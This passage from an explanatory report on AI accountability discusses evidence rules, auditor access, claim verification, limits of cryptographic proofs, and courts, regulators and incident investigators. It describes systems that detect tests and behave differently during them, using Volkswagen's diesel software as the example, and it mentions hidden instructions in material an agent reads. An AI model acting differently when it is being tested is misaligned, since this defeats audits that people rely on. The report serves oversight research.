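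The penalties for losing evidence therefore matter more in chatbot cases. In American federal courts, a judge can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it, but only if that party meant to deprive the other side of it. If the party was merely careless, the judge can impose milder measures. The EU's product liability directive is tougher, since it presumes that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, whatever the reason.

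American judges can still obtain and release a great deal of evidence, as the orders against UnitedHealth and in the Tumbler Ridge cases show. But they do so only after somebody has been harmed and has found a lawyer, while auditors can look at evidence earlier.

### What auditors can test, and with what access

Researchers disagree about how much access an auditor needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, by Cen and Alur, argues that black-box access is easy to standardise and reasonably balances effective auditing with the protection of trade secrets and private data. Casper and colleagues consider it insufficient for rigorous audits.

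Cen and Alur compare an audit to a statistical test and to a trial. The auditor starts by assuming that the system complies with some rule, much as a court presumes innocence, and asks whether the evidence is strong enough to reject that assumption. Suppose an auditor tests whether the triage tool treats women and men alike by running it on 1,000 pairs of invented patients who differ only in recorded sex. The tool gives both patients the same category in 910 pairs, ranks the woman as less urgent in 60, and ranks the man as less urgent in 30.

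If the tool had no tendency either way, the 90 unequal pairs should split roughly evenly. A split at least as lopsided as 60 to 30 would happen by chance only about once in 500 tests, so the auditor can reject the assumption of equal treatment without seeing the tool's weights. The result does not prove that the tool ranks women wrongly, since heart attacks differ between the sexes and some differences in ranking may be justified. A test like this also does not detect the problem in the original case, where the tool might treat a woman and a man without chest pain identically and serve women worse because more of them lack that symptom.

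Queries and replays can easily miss rare behaviour. An auditor with the weights can search for inputs that trigger such behaviour, or train the model a little further to check for a capability it normally does not display. Casper and colleagues emphasise these advantages and also value documents about how the company built and tested the system, which can show an auditor where to look.

Black-box tests can also fail because the system being tested detects them. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected laboratory tests and reduced their emissions while the tests ran. Researchers exposed the discrepancy with another black-box test, measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads, where the software did not detect that the cars were being tested. Showing that the cheating was deliberate, and who knew about it, required the software and the company's internal records.

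The two papers disagree less than they appear to, since Cen and Alur regard black-box access as a minimum. They also offer a way to decide how much more access an auditor should get, which depends on the claim.

| A company's claim | What an auditor would need to test it |
|---|---|
| "The tool gives a woman and a man with identical entries the same category" | Many pairs of queries |
| "The chatbot never explains how to make this poison" | Queries for common failures, the model's internals for rare ones |
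| "This is the version the hospital used in May" | Deployment records or version attestation |
| "We tested the tool on women before selling it" | Dated test reports and the test data |
| "We investigate every complaint" | Complaint files, meeting records and interviews |

Nobody can test the last two claims by querying the model, and these are often the claims that decide fault.

For this reason, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that auditors examine the whole company, including its information security, internal use of models and safety decisions, as well as the models themselves. Auditors would see governance records and interview staff. The proposal has four "AI Assurance Levels", from the first, at which auditors rely heavily on what the company provides, to the fourth, at which they can rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues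 recommend the first level, which they call the peak of current practice, for frontier AI in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They say the top two levels are not yet feasible.

Public documents are a poor substitute. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims published by 12 model developers and found that outsiders could directly verify only 21% of them, about 13, from the material released with them. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* used a different scale to rate 412 claims from model descriptions and evaluation reports. It rated 38.1% of all the claims as well supported by evidence, but only 26.3% of those about safety. A poorly supported claim may still be true, but someone harmed after relying on it could not have checked it.

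An audit from March may not describe the system that hurt somebody in May. Brundage and colleagues note that a change to the model or the software around it can make a correct finding misleading within days, so they want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. The audit could be better evidence of what the company knew, if the auditors had warned its board about the fault that caused the harm. Outsiders might not learn of the warning, because Brundage and colleagues' proposal allows companies to publish a summary and keep the full report for directors, executives and sometimes regulators.

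Auditors' independence is another concern, since companies often pay for their own audits. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, observe waiting periods before moving to or from an AI company, and answer to a body that can revoke their accreditation. They also call for urgent research into other ways to pay auditors.

### When a proof creates too much trust

Some researchers hope to replace part of this trust in people with mathematics. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how outsiders could get reliable evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to the weights. They considered methods including cryptographic proofs and special hardware.

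*Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) warns that such verification can make accountability worse. Researchers have to simplify a governance problem to express it as a computation, and the paper argues that they share unexamined assumptions. Dishonest companies can exploit the difference between the real problem and the simplified one, while the public trusts them more because they passed a technical check.

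Suppose the triage company proves cryptographically that a particular model scored 95% on a particular set of test cases. The proof can be valid even if only 2% of those cases were women with heart attacks, and a model that got all of them wrong could still score as high as 98%. A hospital manager who reads "mathematically verified" may not think to ask which patients the test included.

This is a good reason to read such proofs narrowly, but not to reject them. A proof that a company used a certain model rules out one kind of lie, and investigators often lack even that. The danger is in treating it as proof of something broader, such as that the model was safe for women. Paris and colleagues themselves want better verification, with non-technical checks alongside the technical ones. In the triage case, a cardiologist who looked through the test set would probably quickly notice that women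 were missing.

### Courts, regulators and accident investigators

Once somebody has obtained the evidence, different bodies use it for different purposes.

| | Courts | Regulators | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the process | An injured person, a state or a prosecutor | The regulator, sometimes after a complaint | The investigators, under rules about which accidents qualify |
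| Main question | Must this defendant pay, or deserve punishment? | Did this company break the rules? | Why did it happen, and how can others prevent it? |
| Usual result | Compensation or a sentence | Orders, fines or withdrawal of a product | Recommendations |
| Main weakness | A settlement can end the inquiry | Harm may occur without a breach of the rules | Companies can ignore the advice |

Courts are the only bodies in the table whose main job includes compensating the victim. They can also hear opposing experts and make each side answer the other's evidence. But a court looks mainly at the parties and claims in front of it. If the woman sued only the software company, the judge might never consider whether the hospital should have bought the tool.

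Regulators can look at all of a company's customers at once and need not wait for a victim. In the European Union, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, can enter a company's premises, copy its records and question its staff. It can also order the company to give access to its AI systems, explain them and keep the data needed to assess whether it is complying with the law. A company that refuses may have to pay up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. The office must also publish its decisions about breaches of the AI Act.

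These powers mainly cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems that belong to very large online platforms or search engines. ChatGPT would probably qualify, but the triage tool would normally come under a national authority. The AI Office also enforces only the AI Act, and most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so for now it has relatively few rules about the safety of individual systems to enforce.

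Accident investigators usually ask the widest questions. In Tempe, the NTSB considered the operator, the software, Uber's management and Arizona's oversight in one report, without a judge first having to decide which of them was a proper defendant. Johnson notes that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has called for similar retrospective analysis of disasters involving algorithms. Permanent accident investigation bodies exist mainly for transport and, in some countries, for health care or industrial accidents.

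In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors include the model's training and the scaffolding around it. Contextual factors include the task and any hidden instructions in material the agent reads. Cognitive factors are errors in how the agent interprets a request or chooses an action. To tell these apart, investigators need activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the tools the agent used.

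For example, suppose an office manager asks an agent to buy 10 laptops and 100 arrive. The activity log shows that the agent entered "10" in the shop's order form, so it did not misread the request. Information about the tool shows that the shop counts orders in boxes of ten. The documentation shows that the developer knew some shops do this but had not added a spending limit or a confirmation step. An investigator who had only the conversation between the manager and the agent would see a correct request and a confident reply that the order was complete, but no explanation for the extra 90 laptops.

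Ezell and colleagues observe that existing systems for reporting AI incidents rely mostly on public information, which leaves out sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning trace and browsing history. They recommend that developers and deployers keep this material and give it to investigators on request. It would help investigators find the causes of an incident but is less suited to deciding who was at fault. For that, investigators would also need to know who had seen earlier failures and what those people did about them.

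Accident investigators can rarely force anyone to act. In September 2017, after an earlier fatal crash involving Autopilot, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. By February 2020 the other five had replied, but Tesla had not. The crash that killed Benavides Leon happened 19 months after the recommendation, on a road Autopilot's automatic steering was not designed for, and it was a jury that later penalized Tesla.

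Investigators accept this weakness partly to get candid accounts. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which could examine a case like the triage one, does not decide blame or liability. The law generally protects what people tell it from disclosure unless the High Court orders otherwise. A nurse who had long doubted the tool might admit this to its investigators after staying silent in front of the hospital's lawyers. The woman's lawyer would have to prove that the hospital knew about the problem, but would not normally get to read the interview.
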